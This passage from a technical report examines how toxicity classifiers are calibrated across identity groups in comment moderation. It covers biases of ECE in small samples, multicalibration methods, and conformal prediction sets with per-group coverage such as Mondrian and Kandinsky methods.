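
The expected values are close to the reported ones for most groups. For the 18,217 background comments, the expected value is only 0.007, so a sizeable gap between small groups and the background would appear even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated for all of them.

These expected values are rough. Comments that mention women or Christians are less often toxic, so fewer of them probably have middling scores. That would lower their expected ECE, and more of their measured ECE would be real miscalibration. Surana also doesn't specify whether the bins divide the toxicity score or the classifier's confidence. If they divide confidence, which is never below 0.5, only eight of the 15 bins would be in use, and the expected value for comments that mention Jewish people would be about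 0.08. The evidence of real miscalibration is strongest for comments that mention white people, where chance would rarely add the extra 0.03.

Surana treats a gap as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero, as all eight intervals do under standard training. But these intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test comments, with some comments appearing more than once. This adds more noise to that of the original sample and pushes ECE up again, which would explain why the intervals lie mostly above the estimates. For comments that mention Black people, for example, the gap is +0.085 and the interval runs from +0.077 to +0.180. A small group with perfectly calibrated scores would probably also have an interval above zero.

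Surana expects that other bins would change the ECE values but not the significance of the gaps. That seems doubtful, because the expected ECE for the Jewish group under perfect calibration falls from 0.10 to about 0.06 with five bins instead of 15, if the lowest bin still holds 50 comments.

### Earlier warnings about small groups

The same problem occurs in medical imaging. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compares a set of images from light-skinned patients with a smaller sample of those images, matched in size to the set from dark-skinned patients. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the two, even though both contained only light-skinned patients. The differences disappeared when the sample sizes were equal. Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so the study used artificial data with known probabilities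 to confirm that the measures themselves depend on sample size.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) concludes that the expected value of a fairness measure should not depend on sample size. It finds that the expected value of ECE with 15 bins does depend on it, most strongly when a model is well calibrated and the sample is small. *meval* (2025), which presents software for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, calls ECE ill-suited to such comparisons for this reason.

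Small samples bias ECE less when the real calibration error is large. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, found an average ECE of 0.263 for samples of 50 sentences and 0.240 for samples of 500. The smaller samples mainly made the result less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.038 instead of 0.008. This supports one of Surana's comparisons, in which reweighting raised the ECE for the same 276 comments about white people from 0.087 to 0.257. Noise is unlikely to explain an increase that large.

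No single minimum sample size makes ECE reliable. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) found almost no bias with 500 cases in its benchmark, but a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an expected ECE of 0.04 on Surana's 566 comments that mention women.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared seven estimators. The least biased put the same number of cases in each bin and used as many bins as possible while the observed rate still rose from one bin to the next. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* got even better results by combining this way of choosing bins with a correction for the expected noise. Researchers can also use the scores alone to estimate what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have with the same scores. A program draws an artificial label for each comment, using its score as the probability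 of "toxic", computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times.

Surana's error rates don't have this problem, because a small sample makes an error rate less precise but not higher on average. With standard training, the error rate exceeded the background's by 19.9 percentage points for comments that mention white people, 16.7 for Black people, 16.5 for gay or lesbian people, 11.6 for Jewish people and 9.3 for Muslims. The background's rate was about 4%, so the classifier mislabeled nearly one in four comments that mention white people.

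These gaps show that the classifier makes worse decisions about some groups. They do not prove that its scores are miscalibrated, because even a calibrated classifier makes more mistakes on comments that are harder to judge.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a classifier to be calibrated for many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. For some small tolerance α, every group g and every score p, a multicalibrated classifier satisfies

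|E[label − score | score = p, group = g]| ≤ α

where a toxic label counts as 1 and a non-toxic one as 0. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) uses a version that averages squared errors and divides the tolerance by the group's share of the data. A group with 1% of the comments may then have ten times the squared error of a group with 10%. This asks less of groups with little data, but it also gives the smallest groups the weakest protection.

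Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm corrects the scores of a trained classifier as follows:

1. Set aside labelled comments that the classifier did not see in training, and note the groups and the score bin of each.
2. For every combination of group and bin, compare the average score with the toxic share.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift the scores of all comments in that combination by the difference.
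4. Check all combinations again, since the shift may have disturbed other groups, and continue until none is outside the tolerance.
5. Apply the same shifts, in the same order, to new comments.

Suppose 100 comments that mention Muslims score between 0.6 and 0.7, with an average of 0.65, and 50 of them are toxic. The algorithm subtracts 0.15 from their scores. Some of these comments also mention women, so the averages for comments that mention women change too, and that group may need a correction in the next round.

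New comments have no identity labels, so the last step needs a second classifier to detect identities, and that classifier's mistakes would lead to wrong corrections.

Small groups are a problem here too, because corrections based on few comments can easily fit noise. The algorithm skips combinations with very few comments, but with bins 0.1 wide and a tolerance of 0.05, it can correct a bin that holds only six comments from a group of 1,000.

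### A test with larger groups

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this algorithm and several alternatives on DistilBERT, using the *WILDS* version of Civil Comments. They defined 13 overlapping groups, including "Muslim" and "not Muslim". The smallest group contains the 8,448 comments that mention Black people, about 1,700 of which would be in the test set. The table gives averages over three random splits of the training and validation data.

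| Correction after standard training | Overall ECE | ECE of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| A newer family of multicalibration algorithms | 0.004 | 0.043 |
| Platt scaling | 0.004 | 0.047 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.002 | 0.032 |

This is better evidence of unequal calibration than Surana's. With about 1,700 comments and the ten bins that Hansen and colleagues used, noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.02, well below 0.065. They got nearly the same result, 0.060, with a measure that smooths over the scores instead of binning them. But they don't report which group was worst calibrated, so the result doesn't confirm Surana's ranking of identities.

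Isotonic regression did best, although it ignores groups. It replaces each score with the observed proportion of toxic comments at that score, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower proportion. If applying the same correction to everyone halves the worst group's error, much of that error probably came from a general distortion of the scores. This distortion would have affected some groups more because more of their comments had scores in the distorted range.

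Temperature scaling also helped the worst group here, but it slightly worsened the overall ECE. Hansen and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and generally selected their corrections by the worst group's error on validation data, whereas Surana minimised the loss over all comments. Choosing a correction mainly for its effect on background comments may miss an improvement for the other comments.

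The differences between the corrections are small compared with their variation across the three splits, which was 0.004 to 0.008 for the worst group. Isotonic regression was also not always the best choice. On Amazon product reviews, with a different neural network, it reduced the worst group's ECE from 0.094 to 0.079, while Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm reduced it to 0.059. However, their algorithm also lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

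Across more than 45,000 runs on tables, images and text, Hansen and colleagues found that multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings. Running one on 100,000 examples could take one to two hours, and many settings brought no improvement. They therefore recommend also trying the traditional corrections, which are quick and need little or no tuning. They left out groups with less than 0.5% of the data because the algorithms overfit when groups are too small, so we can't tell from their results whether any of these methods would help a group as small as Surana's smallest.

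### Multicalibration at Meta

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that corrects scores without needing a list of groups. A developer supplies features, such as a user's age and country, and the method finds combinations of feature values for which the scores are wrong. It trains a series of small decision trees to predict the label from the features and the current score, then uses their output to correct the score. Correcting the scores for one combination can make them less accurate for another, so the method repeats the process with the corrected scores until the loss on validation data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the scores unchanged.

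On 11 public datasets of tabular census, health or financial data, the method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across many automatically generated groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by about 10%, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm by about 1%. For groups that researchers had specified in advance, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36%, respectively. Isotonic regression did much worse on these datasets than on Civil Comments, so the best method for one kind of data may not be the best for another.

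Meta uses the method in hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, 24 did significantly better with it than with Platt scaling. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it lowered ECE for 86% but raised it by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues inspected some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data.

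None of these results is broken down by demographic group, and Tax and colleagues don't report whether any of the models moderate content. To protect mention groups in a comment section, a site would have to provide features that indicate which identities each comment mentions.

Tax and colleagues also use a measure of calibration that separates the size of an error from the evidence for it. They sort the comments by score and find the range of scores in which the labels and scores differ most in total. Dividing that difference by the number of comments gives the size of the error. Dividing the error by the standard deviation expected from chance gives the strength of the evidence, which averages about 1.6 for a calibrated classifier if the sample is large. An error of 0.05 could be 20 standard deviations in one group but only 2 in another, where it might be due to chance.

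To summarise many groups, they take the group with the strongest evidence of error. This avoids flagging an error based on only a few comments, but it makes large groups more likely to be chosen. A serious error in 83 comments about Jewish people could be missed because there is stronger evidence for a trivial error in thousands of comments about women, so a site should also check the size of the error in each group.

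### Guarantees about differences between groups

Another approach is to choose among several corrections by how unequal their errors could be across groups. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, tested this on Civil Comments with four groups: comments that mention Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They applied 50 versions of a one-parameter Platt correction to a ready-made toxicity classifier. They measured error by the Brier score, the squared difference between a comment's score and its label.

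For each version, their method computes an upper limit on the average error and on the largest difference between the groups' median errors. The limits hold with high probability for any distribution of comments, as long as new comments come from the same distribution as the sample. With 100 comments per group, the limit on the average error was 0.327, and the observed value was 0.204. The limit on the difference between medians was 0.016, and the observed value was 0.00004. An older way of computing the limits gave a much looser limit of 0.076 for the difference.

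But a small difference between medians is weak evidence of fairness here. The median error was close to zero, so the average of 0.204 must come from a minority of comments that the classifier got badly wrong. Two groups could have the same median even if the classifier badly misjudged 10% of one group's comments and 30% of the other's.

The guarantee also concerns error rather than calibration. A group with many ambiguous comments has a higher Brier score even if its scores are perfectly calibrated. Because the method applies the same correction to every group, it can find the best compromise between them but cannot correct each one separately.

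### When the mix of comments changes

A classifier can also lose its calibration for a group after it goes into use. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) finds, with tabular data, that scores become miscalibrated for a group when the share of positive cases in that group changes. Perspective's scores are misleading in ordinary comment sections for the same reason: Jigsaw normalised them on data with far more toxic comments. If the share changes for only one group, the other groups' scores can remain accurate, so a check on all groups combined may not detect the problem.

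This matters for platforms that estimate how much toxic content they host by averaging a classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier scores comments about one topic 0.1 too high and all others 0.1 too low. If that topic makes up half the comments, the errors cancel and the estimate is correct. If it grows to 80% of comments after a news event, the estimate is 6 percentage points too high, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

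Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that multicalibration with respect to the features that change is enough to prevent biased prevalence estimates in a new population, while calibration on average is not. In their simulations, the bias of standard methods grew as the new population differed more from the old one, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to zero.

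A platform can instead count the classifier's yes-or-no verdicts and correct the total for the classifier's known error rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows why this matters when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and a language model catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless. If the error rates are right, the correction removes this bias exactly.

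But a platform's overall error rates can be wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1% of the comments about a group break the rules, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags 2.9% in total. If the platform corrects that figure using its overall false alarm rate of 0.5%, it will estimate that 2.7% of comments about the group break the rules, nearly three times the true share.

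### Language-model moderators

There appear to be no published calibration results by demographic group for the language models that now moderate content, or for guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The DistilBERT results cannot be assumed to apply to a language model that follows a written policy, because such a model does not learn to judge toxicity from Civil Comments labels. It may not share DistilBERT's associations between identity words and toxicity, though it could have others from its own training.

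The closest studies concern other tasks. *The Confidence Trap* measures calibration and gender bias together, but on WinoBias, a set of sentences used to test whether models associate occupations with a gender. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that choose the better of two answers. On five benchmarks, the correction reduced known biases and made the judgements more accurate. The correction works on an already trained model, so a platform could try something similar on a moderation model if it can get a confidence value for each verdict and has enough labelled comments about each group.

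## Why can prediction sets fail one group while holding overall?

Conformal prediction uses toxicity scores to build prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, even if the scores are badly calibrated as probabilities. But the guarantee applies only to comments overall, so the sets can contain the correct label for 90% of all comments and for a much smaller share of those that mention Muslims.

### Building the sets by hand

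Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Its held-out labelled comments form the calibration sample. Despite its name, this sample does not make the scores calibrated. It only sets a threshold, as follows:

1. For each comment in the calibration sample, compute a nonconformity score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. For a non-toxic comment this equals the toxicity score, and for a toxic comment it is one minus the toxicity score. A high value means that the classifier was badly wrong.
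2. Sort the n nonconformity scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate the site accepts. This value is the threshold q.
3. For a new comment, work out the nonconformity score that each label would have if it were correct. The prediction set contains every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose a site wants 80% coverage and has a calibration sample of ten comments:

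| Toxicity score | Annotators' label | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Non-toxic | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | Non-toxic | 0.05 |
| 0.08 | Non-toxic | 0.08 |
| 0.91 | Toxic | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | Non-toxic | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | Non-toxic | 0.15 |
| 0.22 | Non-toxic | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | Non-toxic | 0.35 |
| 0.64 | Non-toxic | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | Toxic | 0.70 |

Since 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, the site takes the ninth value, so q = 0.64. A new comment's set contains "non-toxic" if its toxicity score is at most 0.64, and "toxic" if the score is at least 0.36. "Thanks, lovely recipe" scores 0.02 and gets {non-toxic}. A comment that scores 0.92 gets {toxic}. The Muslim mother's comment about the idiotic article scores 0.62 and gets both labels.

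The formula uses n + 1 because the new comment is ranked along with the other ten. If it comes from the same population as they do, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places. The set contains the correct label if that place is among the lowest nine, which has a probability of 9/11, or 82%. Using the eighth-lowest score as the cutoff, as 10 × 0.8 would suggest, gives a probability of only 8/11, or 73%.

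For any classifier, the general guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit on coverage requires that no two nonconformity scores are equal. A poor classifier has the same coverage guarantee as a good one, but its sets are less useful because more of them contain both labels.

This probability also averages over all the calibration samples the site might have drawn. Coverage with any one sample can be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that, for a target of 90%, 1,000 calibration comments typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. With the ten comments above, the standard deviation of coverage alone is about 11 percentage points.

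### The one assumption

The coverage guarantee requires the calibration comments and the new comment to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Comments drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, warn that coverage may be wrong if the condition fails, for example when data change over time.

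Online comments keep changing after a site sets its threshold. If users invent an insult, the classifier may give comments containing it a toxicity score of 0.1. Their nonconformity score is then 0.9, and their prediction sets leave out the correct label. After a terrorist attack, comments that mention Muslims may become more numerous and more hostile within hours. A threshold set on a news site may also fail on a gaming forum, where players insult each other as a joke.

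The way a site collects labels can also break exchangeability. The cheapest labels come from comments its moderators have already reviewed, but those comments reached the queue because the classifier was unsure about them. A threshold based on them is likely to be too high for ordinary comments, so too many sets will contain both labels. Comments under the same article also resemble each other, so 1,000 comments from ten articles are a less reliable guide to the next article than 1,000 comments that each come from a different article.

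### What the average hides

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only marginal coverage, the average over all comments. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write it as a weighted sum:

marginal coverage = Σ (group's share of comments) × (group's coverage)

Suppose a group makes up 5% of comments and has coverage of 0.71, while the other 95% have coverage of 0.91. Marginal coverage is 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.90, which meets a 90% target despite the group's low coverage. Among 10,000 comments, the sets miss the correct label for 145 of the group's 500 comments, or 29%, compared with 9% of the others.

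Overall coverage can also be high when coverage for one label is low. In the part of Civil Comments with identity labels, 11% of comments are toxic. If prediction sets cover 95% of non-toxic comments but only 50% of toxic ones, overall coverage is 0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.50 ≈ 0.90. A site would then report 90% coverage even though its sets omit "toxic" for half of toxic comments.

The smaller a group is, the further its coverage can fall without breaking the overall guarantee. If marginal coverage is 90%, a group that makes up a share w of the comments must have coverage of at least 1 − 0.1/w. This minimum is 19% for the 12.3% of *WILDS* test comments that mention women. For the 5.2% that mention Muslims and the 3.6% that mention Black people, the formula gives a negative number, so the guarantee would hold even if every prediction set for these comments missed the true label.

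A coverage gap between groups also makes marginal coverage sensitive to changes in the mix of groups. If a news event raises the share of the group with 0.71 coverage from 5% to 20%, marginal coverage drops to 0.87, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured a gap in error rates between legitimate emails and spam in a spam filter. The prediction sets were meant to include the correct label 95% of the time. The dataset had 4,601 emails, with 999 used for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Over eight random splits, the sets missed the correct label for 3.64% of legitimate emails and 9.06% of spam. When Vovk set a separate threshold for each label, the error rates became nearly equal, at 5.10% and 5.15%.

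The sets were also wrong more often for messages with few dollar signs (6.70%) than for those with many (2.86%). The overall error rate implies that about 39% of the messages were spam, so coverage can be low even for a common label. Toxic comments are a much smaller share of comment sections, so they have even less influence on the threshold.

### Where the gaps come from

One cause is that toxic labels are rare. In a calibration sample of 1,000 comments with 110 toxic ones, the 890 harmless comments largely determine the threshold. If the classifier scores those well, the prediction sets can reach 90% coverage overall with a low threshold, even if the classifier misses much of the abuse.

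In *WILDS*, the classifier with standard training labelled 92.2% of test comments correctly, so at least that share have a nonconformity score of 0.5 or less. For a target of 90%, a large calibration sample drawn from the same comments would therefore put the threshold at or below 0.5. Practically no prediction set would then contain both labels, and a set could contain the correct label only if the classifier's prediction was correct.

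Coverage in any group then cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy in that group, which was 57.4% for toxic comments that mention "other religions". Some comments with middling scores would get an empty set. Replacing every empty set with the more likely label would raise the group's coverage only to 57.4%.

Toxicity scores that are too high for comments with identity mentions also cause coverage gaps. With a threshold of 0.4, a harmless comment scored 0.3 gets a set that contains "non-toxic". If the word "Muslim" adds 0.2 to the score, the set loses that label. The same increase helps a toxic comment by raising its score from 0.5 to 0.7, which gives it the set {toxic}. Coverage for the whole group can therefore stay at 90% while errors shift from toxic comments to harmless ones, so a site should check coverage for each label within each group.

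Noisier labels also lower coverage. If annotators often split six to four over comments about a group, even the best classifier will often disagree with the recorded label.

Coverage can also differ between groups when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 85% of comments belong to Group A, where each has a 5% chance of being toxic, and 15% belong to Group B, where each has a 30% chance. The classifier gives them scores of 0.05 and 0.30. Harmless comments in Group A have a nonconformity score (one minus the probability assigned to the true label) of 0.05 and make up 81% of all comments. Harmless comments in Group B have a nonconformity score of 0.30 and bring the total to 91%, so the threshold for a 90% target is 0.30. Every prediction set then contains only the label "harmless", which is correct for 95% of comments in Group A and 70% in Group B.

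Every comment then gets {non-toxic}, which is correct for 95% of Group A and 70% of Group B. The scores are equally reliable for both groups, but the sets are less reliable for Group B because the same threshold applies to comments that are easy to judge and those that are hard to judge. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this method gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often.

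### Adaptive prediction sets

Romano and colleagues designed a different nonconformity score to reduce this problem, now known as adaptive prediction sets (APS). It ranks the labels from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the correct label. It then subtracts a random fraction of that label's own probability:

APS score = (sum of probabilities up to and including the label) − U × (the label's probability)

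Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn anew for each comment. In Group B, "non-toxic" has a probability of 0.7, so its APS score is 0.7 − 0.7U, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.7. The score for "toxic" is 1 − 0.3U, which lies between 0.7 and 1. Since 70% of the comments are non-toxic and 30% are toxic, the scores of the correct labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same is true in Group A, or in any group with calibrated scores. A threshold of about 0.9 therefore gives 90% coverage in both groups:

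| | Coverage with the simple score | Sets with the simple score | Coverage with APS | Sets with APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | All {non-toxic} | 90% | 95% {non-toxic}, 5% empty |
| Group B | 70% | All {non-toxic} | 90% | 33% {non-toxic}, 67% both labels |

Group B's higher coverage comes entirely from sets that contain both labels, which leave the decision open. Because of the random draw, two identical comments can also get different sets, so a site might publish one and hold the other for review.

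The randomisation is hard to avoid with only two labels. Without it, the less likely label always has an APS score of 1. If the set contains only labels that score at most q, then either every set contains both labels or none does. In the example, q would be 0.95 and coverage would again be 95% for Group A and 70% for Group B. Angelopoulos and Bates say that users of conformal prediction usually leave out the randomisation. That may do little harm with 1,000 labels, but with two it prevents the size of the set from adapting to the uncertainty about each comment.

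Romano and colleagues tested APS on simulated data with ten labels, where they could give each method the true probabilities. They searched for the region with the lowest coverage that contained at least 10% of the cases. Coverage in that region stayed close to 90% with APS but fell well below 90% with the simple score.

On images of handwritten digits, APS also reached 90% coverage in the worst region when it used a neural network. With a random forest, which seems to have estimated the probabilities poorly, every method fell short of 90%. APS therefore does not reliably correct errors in the classifier's scores. If a classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.1 to comments from a small group and 40% of them are toxic, as might happen with veiled hate, APS returns {non-toxic} for nearly all of them and includes the true label for only 60%.

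### Nine hundred versions of one model

Coverage for a group also depends on how developers build the classifier. *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* (Broden, Simson and Kern, 2026) studies this with a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of a set of plausible modelling choices. It uses German social security records rather than toxic comments, and predicts whether people who have just lost their jobs will stay unemployed for more than a year.

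They built 900 versions of the model by varying the type of model, the amount and years of training data, the scaling of the features, and whether the model could use attributes such as sex and nationality. Half of the versions left non-German people out of the training data. The training data ended in 2014. The calibration sample contained 86,692 periods of unemployment from 2015, and the test set 89,710 from 2016. With a target of 90%, the median coverage across the 900 versions was as follows:

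| Group | Median coverage |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.17% |
| Women | 91.00% |
| Non-Germans | 91.14% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.60% |

Coverage looks fine for women and for non-Germans as separate groups, but it falls short for non-German women. Among non-Germans, coverage above the target for men offsets coverage below it for women. Results for broad mention groups could hide the same pattern.

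The median shortfall from the target is small, at 1.4 percentage points. But coverage for the non-German groups varied far more from version to version than overall coverage did, so a developer who builds only one model could get a much worse result by chance. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, produced smaller sets than simpler models but lower coverage for non-German women. Choosing the model with the smallest average set, which would look the most confident, could therefore make coverage worse for this group.

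All 900 versions were tested on people who became unemployed in the same year, so their results are not independent evidence that non-German women get lower coverage. The calibration and test data also came from different years, which may violate exchangeability. Broden and colleagues point out that coverage then holds only approximately, with an error that depends on how much the data have drifted. The study is good evidence that modelling choices can change a small group's coverage while overall coverage stays on target, but we can't infer from it how large the effect would be for toxicity classifiers.

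### Why no method can cover every comment equally

The strictest remedy would be to guarantee 90% coverage for each individual comment, whatever it says and whomever it mentions:

P(the set contains the correct label | comment = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x

Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual comment without assumptions about the data. If each exact comment is vanishingly rare, any method with this guarantee must include each possible label at least 90% of the time. With two labels, its sets therefore contain at least 1.8 labels on average. A method that ignores the comment can meet the same guarantee with an average of 1.8 labels by returning both labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

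Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, applied here to comments. Suppose the site has never seen a comment x, and a second world is identical to ours except that one comment in a billion is exactly x, and x is always toxic. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every comment in every world must include "toxic" in the prediction set for x at least 90% of the time in that second world.

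A calibration sample of 1,000 comments from the second world, where x is always toxic, has only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing x. The sample therefore almost never provides evidence of which world it came from, so the method must include "toxic" for x almost as often in our world as in the second. The same argument with a world where x is always harmless shows that the method must include "non-toxic" too. Because x could be any comment, even "Thanks, lovely recipe" would usually get both labels.

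The proof applies only to data in which no exact input has a positive probability, but some comments, such as "Thanks!", recur. By the same reasoning, the 90% figure falls by at most n × p for a comment with probability p. Most comments longer than a few words appear only once, so the difference is negligible for them.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee, coverage for every subgroup above a minimum size, is achievable. A crude way to achieve it is to raise marginal coverage. If marginal coverage is 99.5%, the sets miss the correct label for at most 0.5% of comments. Even if all those misses fell on a single group with 5% of the comments, that group would still have 90% coverage. However, requiring 99.5% coverage produces many more sets that contain both labels.

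Barber and colleagues proved, for predictions of numbers rather than labels, that no method can do essentially better than this crude solution, because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of cases, such as one made up mostly of cases the method gets wrong. They found that useful guarantees are possible when the subgroups come from a restricted class, such as groups of patients who resemble each other.

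The impossibility results therefore don't rule out equal coverage for comments that mention women, Muslims or Black people. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists coverage by group and by label among the achievable alternatives. If the groups don't overlap and the site knows which group each comment belongs to, it can set a separate threshold for each group, as Vovk did for spam and legitimate email. But some comments mention more than one group, and the method Bairaktari and colleagues tested on toxic comments is designed for overlapping groups.

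## Can coverage be made equal across overlapping groups?

A site can bring coverage close to one target in many overlapping groups if it has enough labelled comments about each group. This requires larger prediction sets for the groups whose comments the classifier labels least accurately, so moderators have to decide more of those comments. Methods differ in which groups they can handle and in whether the site needs to know which groups a new comment mentions.

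### A separate threshold for each group

To set a separate threshold for each group, a site first splits its calibration sample by group. Suppose the thresholds are 0.40 for background comments and 0.70 for comments that mention Muslims. The Muslim mother's comment about the idiotic article has a toxicity score of 0.62, so its nonconformity score is 0.38 for "toxic" and 0.62 for "non-toxic". With the background threshold, its prediction set would be {toxic}, and the site might remove it. With the threshold for comments that mention Muslims, the set would contain both labels, and a moderator would decide.

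Vovk and others published this method in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction. Bairaktari and colleagues explain that the name refers to the separate rectangles in Piet Mondrian's paintings. The groups can depend on the label as well as the text. In class-conditional conformal prediction, which Vovk tested on spam, they depend only on the label. A site then compares the score for "toxic" with a threshold set on toxic comments, and the score for "non-toxic" with a threshold set on non-toxic comments.

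In 2020, Romano, Barber and others proposed the same goal for demographic groups and called it equalized coverage. It requires equal coverage in every group but allows set sizes to differ. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, consider this an advantage because larger sets for one group let decision-makers see that the classifier is less reliable for that group.

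With n_g calibration comments from group g, the usual guarantee holds within the group:

1 − α ≤ coverage in group g ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n_g + 1)

The method gives no single threshold for the comment about the Black Muslim woman who runs a bakery, because the comment belongs to three groups with different thresholds. A site could treat every combination of identities as its own group, but Zhou and Sesia warn that the number of combinations grows exponentially. The eight identities in *WILDS* and the two labels give 512 combinations. Even if all were equally common, using 1,000 calibration comments for each would require 512,000 comments, more than the 448,000 in the whole benchmark.

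### The most cautious threshold

Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by using the highest threshold among a comment's groups. If the thresholds for comments that mention women, Muslims and Black people are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, the comment about the neighbour gets 0.70. Raising a threshold can add labels to a prediction set but never removes any, so every group keeps at least its target coverage.

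However, coverage in some groups ends up well above the target. Comments that mention both women and Black people get the threshold of 0.70, which pushes coverage for women above 90% and gives more of these comments both labels. If there is no information about which groups new comments mention, the site has to use the highest group threshold for all of them.

### One regression for all groups

A more precise method adds up adjustments for each of a comment's groups. The threshold might start at 0.45, with 0.20 added if the comment mentions Black people, 0.10 added if it mentions Muslims and 0.05 subtracted if it mentions women. The neighbour's comment would then get 0.70. In symbols,

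q(x) = Σ β_g × (1 if comment x is in group g, otherwise 0)

where β_g is the adjustment for group g, and one of the groups contains all comments.

To find the adjustments, the method minimises the pinball loss, which penalises a threshold θ for its distance from a nonconformity score s:

ℓ_α(θ, s) = (1 − α)(s − θ) if s ≥ θ, and α(θ − s) if s < θ

With a 90% target, α is 0.1. A threshold 0.2 below the score gives a loss of 0.18, while one 0.2 above it gives a loss of 0.02. Raising the threshold slightly lowers the total loss by 0.9 times the increase for each score above the threshold, and adds 0.1 times the increase for each score below it. These changes cancel out when nine scores lie below the threshold for every one above, which is what 90% coverage requires. For the ten comments in the earlier example, with a target of 80%, the largest threshold with the lowest total loss is 0.64, the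 same value that sorting the scores gave.

The same reasoning works for overlapping groups. Changing the adjustment for Muslims moves the thresholds of all comments that mention Muslims and no others. If no such change can reduce the loss, about 10% of the scores in that group must lie above their thresholds. The same must hold for every other group at the same time, even if many comments belong to several groups.

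The regression equalises coverage only for the groups on its list. Coverage could still fall short for comments about Black women, as it did for non-German women in Broden and colleagues' study, so a site that wants to protect these comments has to add them as a group. Without the group that contains all comments, a comment that mentions none of the listed identities would get a threshold of zero and an empty set.

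Jung and others (2023) fit this regression once and use it for every new comment. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, instead refit it for each new comment. They also recast conditional coverage as coverage under a range of changes in the data. For example, if coverage is 90% in a group and 90% among all other comments, overall coverage stays at 90% when a news event raises the group's share of comments from 5% to 20%. But this doesn't help if the comments within a group change, such as when users invent a new insult.

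Both methods can define groups only by a comment's text. A site can therefore protect comments that mention Muslims as a group, but it can't protect the toxic and harmless ones separately, so errors could still shift between the two.

### Kandinsky conformal prediction

Bairaktari and colleagues named their method after Wassily Kandinsky, whose paintings contain overlapping circles. Its groups can overlap, depend on the label, and be known only as probabilities. The threshold becomes

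q(x, y) = Σ β_g × P(comment belongs to group g | x, y)

where y is the label under consideration. The site first finds the adjustments from its calibration sample:

1. For each of the n calibration comments, draw a random number ε and use it to compute the nonconformity score s of the correct label. The randomness breaks ties between scores.
2. Choose the adjustments β_g that minimise the average pinball loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ_α(q(x_i, y_i), s_i).

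It then builds a prediction set for each new comment:

1. Draw a new random number.
2. For each label y, compute the nonconformity score the comment would have if y were correct.
3. Include y if this score is below q(x, y).

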